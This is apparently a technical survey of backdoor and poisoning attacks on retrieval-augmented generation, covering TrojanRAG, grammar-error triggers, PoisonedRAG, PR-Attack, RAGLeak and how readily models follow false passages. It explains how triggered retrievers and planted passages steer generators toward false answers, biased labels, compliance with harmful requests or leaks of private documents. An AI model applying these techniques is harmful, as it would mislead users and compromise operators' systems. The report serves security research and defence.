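# Joint retriever–generator backdoors in retrieval-augmented generation

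## Retrieval-augmented generation and the places a backdoor can sit

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions using passages from an outside collection, called the corpus. One model, the retriever, selects the passages. A language model, the generator, receives them with the question and writes the answer. A language model on its own can draw only on what it learned in training, which goes out of date. Developers can update the information a RAG system uses by editing the corpus, without retraining.

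The same arrangement also lets outsiders influence the answers. A joint backdoor exploits both retrieval and generation. When a query contains a certain trigger, the retriever returns a passage the attacker chose, and that passage leads the generator to produce the output the attacker wants. On other queries, the system behaves normally.

### One question through the system

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) describes a retriever design that much later work builds on. One example in the paper pairs a question about who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage that names Sala Baker as the actor who played the villain Sauron. A keyword search has trouble matching the two because the question uses "bad guy" and the passage uses "villain", whereas a dense retriever compares vectors instead of words.

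Most of the work happens before anyone asks the question. A passage encoder $E_P$ turns every passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in this design, and the system stores the vectors in an index. Karpukhin and colleagues indexed some 21 million passages of 100 words each from Wikipedia. When the question arrives, a second encoder $E_Q$ turns it into a vector of the same length, and the retriever scores each passage by the dot product of the two:

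$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

The score is high when the vectors point in similar directions. Many retrievers use cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. The retriever returns the $k$ highest-scoring passages, the top-k, and only these reach the generator.

The system then assembles a prompt out of an instruction, the retrieved passages and the question. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the whole process as

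$$y = F(q, R(q,\mathcal{D}), P)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the corpus, $R(q,\mathcal{D})$ the top-k passages, $P$ the instruction prompt, $F$ the generator and $y$ the answer. With the right passage in the prompt, the generator answers "Sauron". Had the retriever returned a fluent passage naming someone else, the generator would have had no obvious reason to treat it differently.

### How the retriever learns what is close

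The encoders start out as general language models with no particular skill at matching questions to passages. Contrastive training supplies it. Each training example holds a question $q$, a passage $p^+$ that answers it, and several passages $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_n$ that do not. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

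The fraction is the exponential of the correct passage's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Suppose the correct passage scores 2 and two wrong ones score 2 and 1. The fraction is then 0.42 and the loss is 0.86. If the correct passage's score rises to 4 and the others don't change, the fraction rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. Lowering a wrong passage's score also reduces the loss, so training moves the question closer to its own passage and further from the others.

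Finding wrong passages takes almost no work, because training runs in batches and the correct passage for one question can serve as a wrong passage for every other question in the batch. A batch of 128 thus gives each question 127 negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues added one "hard" negative per question, a passage that shares many of the question's words but lacks the answer. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) still uses the same kind of loss, with batches of 2,048 and three hard negatives, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses it with a temperature of 0.02. The temperature is a constant that divides every score before the exponential, so a small value magnifies small differences between scores.

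The loss measures only how well the encoders fit the training pairs, not whether $p^+$ is true or even relevant. An attacker who controls the training can pair a triggered query with a passage of their own, and minimizing the same loss will pull their embeddings together. This may not take much data. Karpukhin and colleagues found that 1,000 training examples were enough for their retriever to beat BM25, the standard keyword method. Their training data contained no backdoor, but the result suggests that these encoders learn new associations readily.

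### Backdoors, triggers and attacks that are always on

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) formally defines a backdoor in a language model. The attacker picks a trigger $t$ and a rule $g(x,t)$ for adding it to an input $x$. The model trains on ordinary pairs $(x, y)$ mixed with poisoned pairs $(g(x,t), y^*)$. It then responds normally to clean inputs and gives the attacker's $y^*$ only when the trigger is present. The definition carries over to retrievers, where $y^*$ is a passage.

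Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, express the same double requirement as a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a$$

The first term preserves ordinary retrieval, the second trains the malicious association, and $\lambda_a$ sets how much weight the attack gets. Triggers need not look unusual. Xu and colleagues describe earlier attacks, including one triggered by natural grammatical errors and another by any query about a selected topic.

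Some attacks are always active. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for one passage able to rank highly for unseen queries across many subjects, and calls it an "always-on retrieval lure". This constant activity is a weakness because, as *PR-Attack* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) argues, poisoning is easier to detect when a system consistently gives the wrong answer. *PR-Attack*'s objective therefore scores the same question twice, once for giving the attacker's answer with the trigger on and once for giving the correct answer with it off.

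Corpus poisoning aimed at one chosen question falls somewhere in between. It does nothing until somebody asks that question, so the question acts as a trigger, but everyone who asks it gets the false answer. Tran and colleagues treat it as separate from backdoors. The distinction matters in practice because an auditor who tries the poisoned question will see the false answer, whereas under PR-Attack the auditor will see the right one unless the trigger is active.

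### Four places to write

The formula $y = F(q, R(q,\mathcal{D}), P)$ also shows what an attacker might alter. Tran and colleagues set out threat models for the corpus, the retriever and the generator, but not for the prompt, which is also in their formula. This report treats the prompt separately because some of the coordinated attacks write to it.

*Backdoor in the Loop* assumes that the attacker controls only the retriever's weights. A malicious provider publishes a trained retriever, which the victim downloads and uses to index a clean corpus. The attacker can raise or lower the rank of documents but cannot add any, so a false answer has to come from documents already in the corpus or from the absence of the right evidence.

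In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker alters no model and only adds a few passages to the corpus, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages that the system will later collect. Most of the research has studied attacks on the corpus. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 42 describe attacks that begin by poisoning the corpus or a similar store, and five describe attacks that begin by manipulating retrieval itself.

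Writing to the prompt is easier than it sounds. Jiao and colleagues point to public marketplaces where users obtain ready-made prompts, and assume an attacker who supplies one. The clearest example of a backdoor in the generator's weights is *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The attacker trains and releases a generator without knowing anything about the victim's retriever or corpus, and the trigger makes the generator leak whatever private documents the retriever has fetched.

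### Three meanings of "joint"

Papers use "joint" or its near-synonyms for three of the many ways an attack could combine these places. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) train the retriever and plant passages for it to find, while keeping the generator frozen.

In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tune the wording of a single planted passage against the retriever and the generator at the same time, without altering any weights.

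In the remaining sense, a planted passage works together with a change later in the pipeline. Jiao and colleagues put a trigger in the prompt. BALD-RAG, an attack from *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024), fine-tunes the generator. Its planted passages contain trigger words, and the fine-tuned generator responds to those words with a harmful decision. The passages are factually accurate, so checking them for false claims would find nothing.

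| Sense of "joint" | Attacker writes to | Left unchanged | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever and corpus together | Retriever weights, corpus | Generator | Cheng and colleagues |
| One passage tuned for both stages | Corpus | Retriever and generator | Wang and colleagues |
| Corpus with an altered prompt or generator | Corpus, plus prompt or generator weights | Retriever | Jiao and colleagues; *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* |

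All three write to the corpus, but only the first also modifies the retriever. A defence that only inspects retriever weights would therefore miss the other two.

### Success as a product of two chances

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a malicious passage must meet. The retriever has to return it for the target question, and the generator has to give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its context. Written as probabilities, with $p^*$ for the target passage:

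$$P(\text{success}) = P(p^* \text{ in top-}k) \times P(\text{generator complies} \mid p^* \text{ in top-}k)$$

In a hypothetical example, an attacker's passage reaches the top five for 95% of triggered queries, and the generator adopts its claim in 40% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 38% of the time. The attacker rewrites the passage to be more persuasive, which doubles compliance to 80%. But the new wording is less similar to the queries, so retrieval falls to 60% and success rises only to 48%. If the attacker could also train the retriever to bring retrieval back to 95%, success would reach 76%. Whether real attacks gain close to this much is an empirical question.

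Experiments that skip the first factor, retrieval, overstate the attack's success. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, re-tested seven attacks that insert text into a product's description to raise its position in an AI system's recommendations. Earlier evaluations had placed the altered document straight into the generator's context, but Yin and colleagues put it back into the corpus and ran the full pipeline, including a reranker, which reorders the retrieved candidates. When they attacked the lowest-ranked candidate, about a fifth of the altered documents failed at retrieval. The attack that had looked best at raising a product's rank survived retrieval only 59% of the time, because its inserted text weakened the document's match with the query. These attacks were not backdoors, but the success rates of their stages multiply in the same way, with the reranker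 as an extra factor.

The second factor is a conditional rate, so researchers have to measure it on the queries where retrieval worked. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks on the stored memories of AI agents, does this by reporting three rates: injection, retrieval given injection, and use given both. Multiplying rates from unrelated experiments gives only a rough guess, because the generator may be easier or harder to mislead on queries where the passage is easy to retrieve.

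The second factor also depends on what else the retriever returned. A more exact version of the formula sums over every possible set $C$ of $k$ passages that includes the target passage:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{C \,\ni\, p^*} P(C \mid q^*)\; P(y^* \mid q^*, C)$$

Here $q^*$ is the triggered query and $y^*$ is the attacker's output. A false passage has much less influence on the answer when four other passages contradict it than when four agree with it. Wang and colleagues observed that higher-ranked poisoned passages generally influenced the answer more. Raising $k$ can increase the first factor but reduce the second, because each extra slot may hold a correct passage.

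In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) varied the number of planted passages in a system that retrieves five. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining several documents, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses with one planted passage and in 96 with five. Part of that rise may come from retrieval, since five passages have more chances of being retrieved than one. But five can also fill the whole context and leave no legitimate evidence in it. Legitimate passages do not always help the defender, and Dahal and Xiong also built a test in which the false answer depends on combining the planted passage with true ones.

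### What the experiments count

Recall@k measures the first factor, the share of queries for which the wanted passage is among the top k. Cheng and colleagues use "recall" differently, for the share of all planted passages that the retriever returns. If an attacker plants three passages per query and the retriever always returns only one of them, their recall is 33%, even though every query retrieves one of the attacker's passages.

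Attack success rate is the share of attacked queries that yield the attacker's chosen output. It usually covers the whole pipeline, though *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) uses the term for the retriever alone and reports a separate "vulnerability rate" for the generated code. Backdoor studies also need to measure clean performance, meaning retrieval and answer quality on queries without the trigger, because a backdoor is hidden only if the system works normally on those queries.

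The measured success of an attack then depends on the scoring rule. Cheng and colleagues report two measures. The exact-match rate is the share of answers that contain the attacker's target string. The keyword-match rate gives partial credit, dividing the length of the longest common subsequence of answer and target by the target's length. Even with no attack, answers generated by the language model Vicuna to questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, scored 45.7% on keyword match with the attacker's targets and 5.0% on exact match. A keyword-match figure therefore means little without this baseline.

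Exact match has a different fault. It counts an answer as a success even if the answer mentions the false claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong rescored their saved answers, using a language model to judge whether each one endorsed the target. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, string matching showed no benefit from TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and resolves conflicts between them. It found 60 successes out of 100 both with and without the defence. In the rescoring, 35 answers endorsed the target without the defence and 11 did with it.

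*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that a refusal normally counts as a failed attack, so a defence can bring the attack success rate close to zero by refusing most queries. Some of the defence papers it reviews also report accuracy, which exposes the problem indirectly, but none gives the share of queries refused.

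## Training one retriever to obey several triggers

An attacker who can alter a retriever's training data and add passages to its corpus can teach the retriever to return a certain kind of passage in response to a trigger, and plant passages of that kind in the corpus. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack of this sort. It later appeared at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*. TrojanRAG, which followed a few months after the first version, trains one retriever to respond to several triggers and adds passages meant to change the generator's answer.

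### Grammar errors as the trigger

Long and colleagues use grammatical errors as the trigger. The attacker never sees the model and doesn't control how the victim trains it, but adds altered examples to the training data and altered passages to the corpus. The errors come from a collection of essays by learners of English, in which annotators had marked 27 types of mistake, such as wrong articles, prepositions and verb forms. Long and colleagues turned the annotators' corrections into a table of 1,037 replacements, each weighted by how often writers make that mistake.

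The attacker then put errors into both the question and the answering passage in a fifth of the training pairs. The passage still answers the question, so a person checking the pairs would find none mislabelled. But contrastive training pulls each question towards its passage, and because both contain errors in these pairs, the retriever learns to treat shared errors as a sign of relevance. In the main experiment, the attacker's 10,000 passages with errors made up 0.048% of the corpus, alongside some 21 million passages from Wikipedia.

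Long and colleagues count an attack as successful when at least one of the attacker's passages appears in the top k results. When the query contained errors, at least one such passage reached the top five for 52% of questions from SQuAD, 42% from TriviaQA and 19% from Natural Questions. The lowest rate among the five datasets was 9%. Without errors, the rate never exceeded 1.5%, and the correct passage reached the top five about as often as with a clean retriever (67.4% against 68.5% on Natural Questions).

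An ordinary retriever may also match ungrammatical queries to ungrammatical passages, so some of this would happen without the backdoor. The main results don't include a clean retriever tested on ungrammatical queries, but a smaller test with another retriever, Contriever, does. In that test, the clean version returned one of the attacker's passages in its top five for 1.6% of ungrammatical queries, and the backdoored version did so for 8.9%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the backdoor training.

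How well the attack works depends heavily on the wrong passages (negatives) used in training, which the victim chooses. On WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google, success in the top five was 3% when every negative came from the same batch and 60% when they were all "hard" negatives found by keyword search. If a fifth of the pairs in a batch contain errors, some of the negatives for an ungrammatical question will be ungrammatical too. The contrastive loss pushes them away from the question, so the retriever learns that errors alone don't make a match. Hard negatives come almost entirely from clean text, so they don't teach it this. Long and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the poisoned passages from the negatives in a mixed setting, and success rose from 10% to 50%. But training on hard negatives alone also made the backdoor easier to notice, because 14% of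 error-free queries then brought up an attacker's passage.

Users can set off a trigger like this by accident. Long and colleagues cite an estimate of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and expect search queries to contain many as well. This suits an attacker who wants to reach many people, but it also makes the trigger easy to remove. In their test on a smaller corpus, having ChatGPT paraphrase each query before retrieval cut the attack's top-five success rate from 6.6% to 0.1%.

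None of these experiments included a generator. The planted passages were mostly random pieces of Wikipedia with errors added, and were unrelated to the question. In one example, the retriever returns an advertisement for a skirt when asked about an actor's height. An attacker could use this to spread spam through a search engine, but nothing in the advertisement would lead a generator to give a wrong height. To control the answer, an attacker needs passages about the question.

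### Passages written for each question

In TrojanRAG, Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the retriever and publishes it with a corpus, presenting the two as a ready-made way to update a language model's knowledge. (Some later attacks edit a retriever's weights directly instead of training it on poisoned pairs.) The attacker prepares the backdoor in four steps.

The attacker first chooses the triggers, which are of two kinds. One is a rare token, a short meaningless string of letters that appears three times in the query. Nobody types it by chance, so only the attacker uses it. The other is an ordinary phrase, such as a polite way of opening a question. Users will type it without knowing what it does, which makes them, in the paper's terms, unintentional accomplices or victims.

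For the question-answering tests, Cheng and colleagues tied each false answer to a question word. A triggered "who" question should produce "Jordan", a "where" question "China" and a "when" question "2024", whatever the question is about. Each link has its own trigger and is a separate backdoor in the same retriever.

A second language model, which the paper calls the teacher (GPT-4 by default), then takes a question and the false answer and writes several short passages supporting that answer. If a passage fails to match the intended answer, the attacker asks again, and two or three rounds were usually enough. The question-answering tests used five planted passages per question.

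Finally, a model condenses the question, the answer and the passages into a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "sang" and a song title. These summaries serve as additional correct passages in training. Each is so short that it contains little besides the link between the question and the false answer, which leaves the retriever less incidental wording to learn from. Cheng and colleagues report that the summaries markedly improved retrieval for both clean and triggered queries. However, their algorithm also makes summaries for the clean queries, and a compact statement of the right answer is easy to retrieve, which may account for some of TrojanRAG's good performance on those queries.

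### Why the generator drops out of the objective

What the attacker cares about is the answer. Let $Q_c$ be the clean questions with their correct answers $y$, let $Q_p$ be the triggered questions with the attacker's answers $y^*$, and let $\mathcal{D}'$ be the corpus with the planted passages added. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker would like retriever weights $\theta$ that achieve

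$$\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{(q,y)\in Q_c}\mathbb{1}\big[F(q,R_\theta(q,\mathcal{D}'))=y\big]\;+\sum_{(q^*,y^*)\in Q_p}\mathbb{1}\big[F(q^*,R_\theta(q^*,\mathcal{D}'))=y^*\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the expression counts clean questions answered correctly plus triggered questions answered falsely.

Gradient descent can't train a network on this objective directly, because the count changes only when an answer flips, and a tiny change in the weights nearly always flips none. The attacker also can't get gradients from the generator, since its interface returns only text. Cheng and colleagues therefore train only the retriever to bring up the planted passages and rely on the generator to follow them. This removes $F$ from the objective and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

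Training only the retriever lets the attacker use it with many generators and leaves nothing in them for an inspector to find. The drawback is that training gets no feedback from the generator, so the loss is the same whether or not the generator accepts a retrieved passage. The attack's success rate is the probability that the retriever returns the attacker's passage multiplied by the probability that the generator then complies with it. Training optimizes only the first, while the second depends on what the teacher wrote.

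The loss that replaces the count is the familiar contrastive one. For a triggered question $q^*$ with $M$ correct passages $t_1,\dots,t_M$, which here are the planted ones, and $K$ irrelevant passages $k_1,\dots,k_K$, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s(q^*,t_m)/\alpha}}{e^{s(q^*,t_m)/\alpha}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s(q^*,k_j)/\alpha}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity score and $\alpha$ the temperature. Clean questions go through the same loss in the same training run, paired with their own correct passages.

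The formula printed in the TrojanRAG paper differs from this one because its denominator contains only the irrelevant passages. Long and colleagues also leave out the correct passage. The standard loss from Karpukhin and colleagues includes it in the denominator, as does the version in *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025). Without that term, the fraction can exceed 1, and the loss can fall below zero and never levels off as the correct passage's score rises. Cheng and colleagues took their training settings from Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, so the omission is probably a slip in the write-up.

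### A corpus of three passages

In this example, the corpus contains a true passage that answers a question, a target passage that gives the false answer, and an unrelated passage. The temperature is 1. Before training, adding the trigger to the question does not change the retriever's scores.

| Passage | Score for the clean question | Score with the trigger, before training | Score with the trigger, after training |
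|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Target | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the clean question, the correct passage is the true one, and its fraction is $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^0)=0.71$, which gives a loss of 0.35. For the triggered question, the passage treated as correct is the target, and its fraction is 0.26, which gives a loss of 1.35.

Moving the target passage closer to the question would reduce the second loss but raise the first, because the target would then score higher for the clean question too. The way out is for the query encoder to treat the trigger as a shift. In the simplest picture, adding the trigger moves the question's vector by some fixed amount $d$:

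$$E_Q(q^*)=E_Q(q)+d$$

Every passage's score then changes by the dot product of $d$ with that passage's vector. If $d$ raises the target's score by 2 and lowers the true passage's by 2, the target comes out on top and its loss falls to 0.07. The clean question's loss is still 0.35, since its vector hasn't moved. (Under the loss as printed, the triggered question's value would be −2.69 and could keep falling for ever.)

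The same shift has to work for hundreds of different questions. This is easier if their target passages have something in common, as they do in TrojanRAG, where all the passages for triggered "who" questions name the same man. A shift towards whatever part of the vector carries that name would bring a question closer to all of them. Cheng and colleagues say they point many questions at one answer for a similar reason, to narrow the range of matches the retriever has to learn.

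The toy case also shows why the choice of wrong passages matters, as it did for the grammar errors. Cheng and colleagues describe theirs as irrelevant passages picked at random from the corpus. If the unrelated passage were the only wrong one, the false target passage's fraction would be 0.88 before any training and its loss just 0.13, even though the true passage still ranks above it. Randomly picked wrong passages therefore do little to teach the retriever to rank the target above the true passage, and that ranking can decide whether any true evidence reaches the generator.

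### Do the triggers interfere with each other?

Cheng and colleagues say that TrojanRAG can activate multiple backdoors "without any interference", and offer a proof and a plot as evidence. The phrase could mean that each trigger works as well alongside the others as it would alone, or that each trigger activates only its own backdoor.

The proof treats ordinary retrieval and each backdoor as separate tasks. It assumes that every task's loss is convex, so its slope is zero only at a minimum. It also assumes that each training step follows only the part of one task's gradient that is perpendicular to the gradients of all the others, so that improving one task doesn't affect the rest. Under these assumptions, training should reach a point that suits every task.

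The loss of a neural text encoder is not convex in its weights, so the argument doesn't apply to the retrievers in the experiments. The published algorithm also follows the gradient of the summed losses rather than taking orthogonal steps. The paper's limitations section leaves adaptive methods for keeping gradients orthogonal as future work.

The step sizes also fail to meet the conditions of the convergence argument, which requires their sum to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite. Cheng and colleagues use a schedule that rises linearly and then falls linearly to zero at the last step, $N$. For any fixed $N$, both sums are finite. If $N$ grows without limit, so do both sums, since even the sum of squares is roughly a third of $N$ times the square of the peak rate.

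The plot shows query and passage vectors after principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few directions along which they vary most. Triggered queries form separate clusters, away from the clean queries. This is good evidence that the retriever can tell the triggers apart, but weak evidence for the paper's claim that the backdoors are orthogonal. A two-dimensional plot has only two perpendicular directions, too few for at least three backdoors and the clean queries. The clusters also don't show which passages the retriever returns.

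Another figure in the paper gives more direct evidence, and it suggests the opposite. Cheng and colleagues tested triggers on backdoors meant for other triggers and still got match rates they call competitive. Even triggers outside the retriever's trigger set worked. They present this as a strength, since an attacker could find new triggers after releasing the model. But it means that a trigger isn't tied to one backdoor. More likely, the wording of the question, such as "who" or "where", determines which planted passage is retrieved, and any of the triggers can activate the retrieval of planted passages in general.

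A proper test of interference would train each trigger alone, train them all together, and compare the results. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for language models that classify text, in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They trained three two-word triggers into three small models, and each trigger's success rate stayed within about two percentage points of its rate when trained alone. On LLaMA 3.2-3B, for example, one trigger succeeded 89.5% of the time when trained alone and 88.2% when trained with the others. This supports the first meaning of non-interference, but for classifiers rather than retrievers. The experiment could not test the second meaning, because every trigger led to the same wrong label, which would hide any case of one trigger setting off another's backdoor.

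Further results from Sivapiromrat and colleagues suggest that triggers do affect each other. The first half of one trigger worked 43% of the time when the model had learned only that trigger, but 71% of the time when it had also learned others with similar embeddings. (The models misclassified about 20% of inputs with no trigger.) The researchers conclude that similar triggers merge into a shared region that responds to a wider range of inputs. Such merging could explain the transfer in TrojanRAG, but nobody can tell from the published figures. Xu and colleagues' later work on retriever backdoors doesn't help either, because they trained a separate retriever for each of their inserted triggers.

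### Results on false answers

Cheng and colleagues tested question answering on Natural Questions, WebQuestions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and text classification on two other datasets. Their main retriever, designed by Karpukhin and colleagues, returned five passages. They also tested two newer retrievers, BGE-Large and UAE-Large. The generators were open models of about seven billion parameters (Vicuna, LLaMA-2, ChatGLM and Gemma), with some runs on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These generators are all now several generations old. About 2–6% of the queries in the question-answering sets were poisoned, and training used four consumer graphics cards.

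The table gives exact-match rates on Natural Questions with rare-token triggers, for the false answer and for the correct one.

| Generator | False answer, clean system | False answer, triggered TrojanRAG | Correct answer to clean questions, clean system | Correct answer to clean questions, TrojanRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% | 39.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.5% | 89.5% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
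| ChatGLM | 57.0% | 83.5% | 43.5% | 40.4% |
| Gemma | 2.5% | 76.5% | 50.5% | 49.4% |

For Vicuna, the attack raises the rate of false answers from 5% to 90% and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than three points, a loss few operators would notice. ChatGLM's result is unusual because the clean system already matched the attacker's answer 57% of the time, which the paper doesn't explain. The attack raises that rate to 83.5%, a gain of only 26.5 points.

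The attack worked less well on HotpotQA, succeeding 75% of the time on Vicuna, but the clean system also does poorly on that dataset's multi-document questions. Better retrievers, BGE-Large and UAE-Large, improved both the answers to normal questions and the backdoor's success rate. Asking the generator to reason step by step didn't protect it and usually made the attack more successful. A simple instruction to reason raised the success rate on Vicuna from 90% to 96.5% on Natural Questions. These tests only prompted 2024 models to reason, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length.

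Ordinary phrases did nearly as well as rare tokens on Natural Questions with Vicuna (89%) but worse on HotpotQA (61%). They also harm users who happen to type the phrase, which the table of clean accuracy doesn't show. Xu and colleagues measured this kind of harm for a different backdoor, one that makes the retriever return irrelevant passages when it sees a common English word. On 90 unmodified questions that naturally contained the word, F1, which scores word overlap between the answer and the reference, was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retrievers. The word appeared in 0.8% and 3% of questions in two question sets they examined.

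### What the comparison leaves out

The 5% figure comes from a clean system, with an ordinary retriever and no planted passages, and the 90% figure comes from a system with both the backdoored retriever and the planted passages. The only other baseline, a backdoor placed in the prompt, got 14.5% with Vicuna. The experiment doesn't test the planted passages with an ordinary retriever, so we can't tell from the results how much of the attack's success comes from training the retriever.

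This matters more if the test questions had planted passages of their own, and they almost certainly did. The paper doesn't describe how it divided the poisoned questions between training and testing, but the exact-match rates for false answers suggest the size of each test set. On HotpotQA, nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/256, as they would be with 256 test questions, and the paper lists 1,756 poisoned questions, or 1,500 plus 256. On Natural Questions the rates are multiples of 1/200 and the count is 1,200. On MS-MARCO they are multiples of 1/300 and the count is 1,800. Subtracting the apparent test set from each count leaves a round number, so the counts most likely include both training and test questions. The corpora contain exactly five planted passages for every counted question.

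If so, the experiments tested the attack only on a list of questions prepared in advance. They don't show that adding the trigger to any "who" question would produce the attacker's name. For a question outside the list, the corpus would hold no passage connecting its subject to the false answer, and the retriever might return a passage that contains the attacker's name but is about a different question. It is unknown whether a generator would accept such a passage. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that TrojanRAG assumes all the passages are in a fixed database and would need further work to operate on open web search.

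It also means that corpus poisoning alone could conceivably have produced much of the 90%. A passage written to answer a particular question tends to score highly for that question in any competent retriever, even one the attacker didn't train. A question's five planted passages could also fill all five places in the prompt.

The backdoor would still be useful to an attacker if it hid the false answers from everyone who doesn't use the trigger. Testing this would require asking the targeted questions without the trigger while the planted passages are in the corpus. The paper reports clean performance on ordinary questions but doesn't say whether these include the targeted ones. The transfer result makes this omission more worrying. If triggers that the retriever never saw in training also bring up the planted passages, the targeted questions might do so without any trigger, and the trigger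 would then add little to ordinary corpus poisoning.

### Biased answers and harmful requests

The scale of poisoning is very different in the two remaining tests. For the bias test, Cheng and colleagues used BBQ, a set of questions that probe for stereotypes by asking, for example, which of two people in a scene was irresponsible, with "unknown" also an option. The attacker picked a fixed answer for each category, such as one nationality for every question about nationality, and used ordinary phrases as triggers. Vicuna and LLaMA-2 gave the fixed answer in 94% of cases on average, and gave the original answer to 92% of clean bias questions.

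This test poisoned half of all queries (29,250 of 58,500) and used as many planted passages as clean ones (58,500 each). Its success rate therefore doesn't show what a small, hidden intervention could do. In the published examples, the fixed answers are usually not among the options in the question, so a generator that returns one is copying a label from a passage rather than favouring one person over another. Testing for a slant that users might miss would need a different experiment.

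The test on harmful requests measured whether retrieved passages can get a generator to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The planted passages contained compliant responses. There were 2.5 million of them against 990,000 ordinary passages, and again half the queries were poisoned. With rare-token triggers, the share of outputs that reproduced the planted content ranged from 15% to 61% across five generators, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated between 29% and 92% of the outputs harmful. When the same models received harmful requests directly, fewer than 10% of their responses were harmful. Vicuna and Gemma were easily compromised, while LLaMA-2 and ChatGLM were more resistant. The retrieval side of the attack was the same for all five, so most of this variation presumably comes from the generators, which TrojanRAG's training doesn't take into account.

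## How retrieved passages produce false answers, slanted framing and followed instructions

TrojanRAG's success on harmful requests varied widely between generators, probably because they differ in how much they rely on retrieved text over what they learned in training. Researchers call a contradiction between these two sources a context–memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from a conflict between retrieved passages. A poisoned prompt often creates both conflicts, because the planted passage contradicts the model's memory and any unpoisoned passages retrieved with it.

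### Why the generator follows the passage

RAG relies on retrieved passages being able to override a model's memory. In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) give the example of a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup that still names France as the latest winner. A passage reporting Argentina's victory should change that answer. But a false passage looks like the same kind of correction, and its text may contain no sign that it is false.

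Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how readily recent models accept such corrections. The test put a single sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, DeepSeek V3 about 96% and Llama 4 Maverick about 85%.

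Many of these cases involved no real conflict with what the models knew, since the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without the sentence. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed it 98.7% of the time on the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects. Jeripity Venkata cites an earlier finding that six models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases even when the passage that came first was unrelated.

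Retrieved passages affect answers partly through the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads mostly pass on information from the prompt, while others mostly supply learned facts. *Memory vs. Context?* reviews evidence that heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the prompt and learned facts changes slightly, so switching off a few heads that favour the prompt may not be a reliable defence.

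### What makes a model more or less likely to follow

The prompt had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek 71%.

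RAG prompts usually tell the generator to rely on the retrieved text. The prompt in *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), for example, tells it to answer from that text and to admit ignorance if the answer isn't there. Telling the model to trust its own knowledge instead would block many false passages, but it would also keep the model from using retrieved facts it doesn't already know, such as who won a recent World Cup. Jeripity Venkata suggests a compromise in which the model checks claims from unverified sources against what it knows, but hasn't tested it against an attacker, who could plant an instruction to skip the check.

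Models also resist a false sentence more when they know the fact well, provided something prompts them to recall it. In another version of the experiment, each model first answered from memory and saw the false sentence only in the next turn. Claude then followed it 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 72% for well-known ones. An ordinary RAG system does not have the model answer from memory first. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) found a similar pattern with conflicting evidence in two languages. Models chose correctly most often when their memory was right in both languages and least often when it was right in neither.

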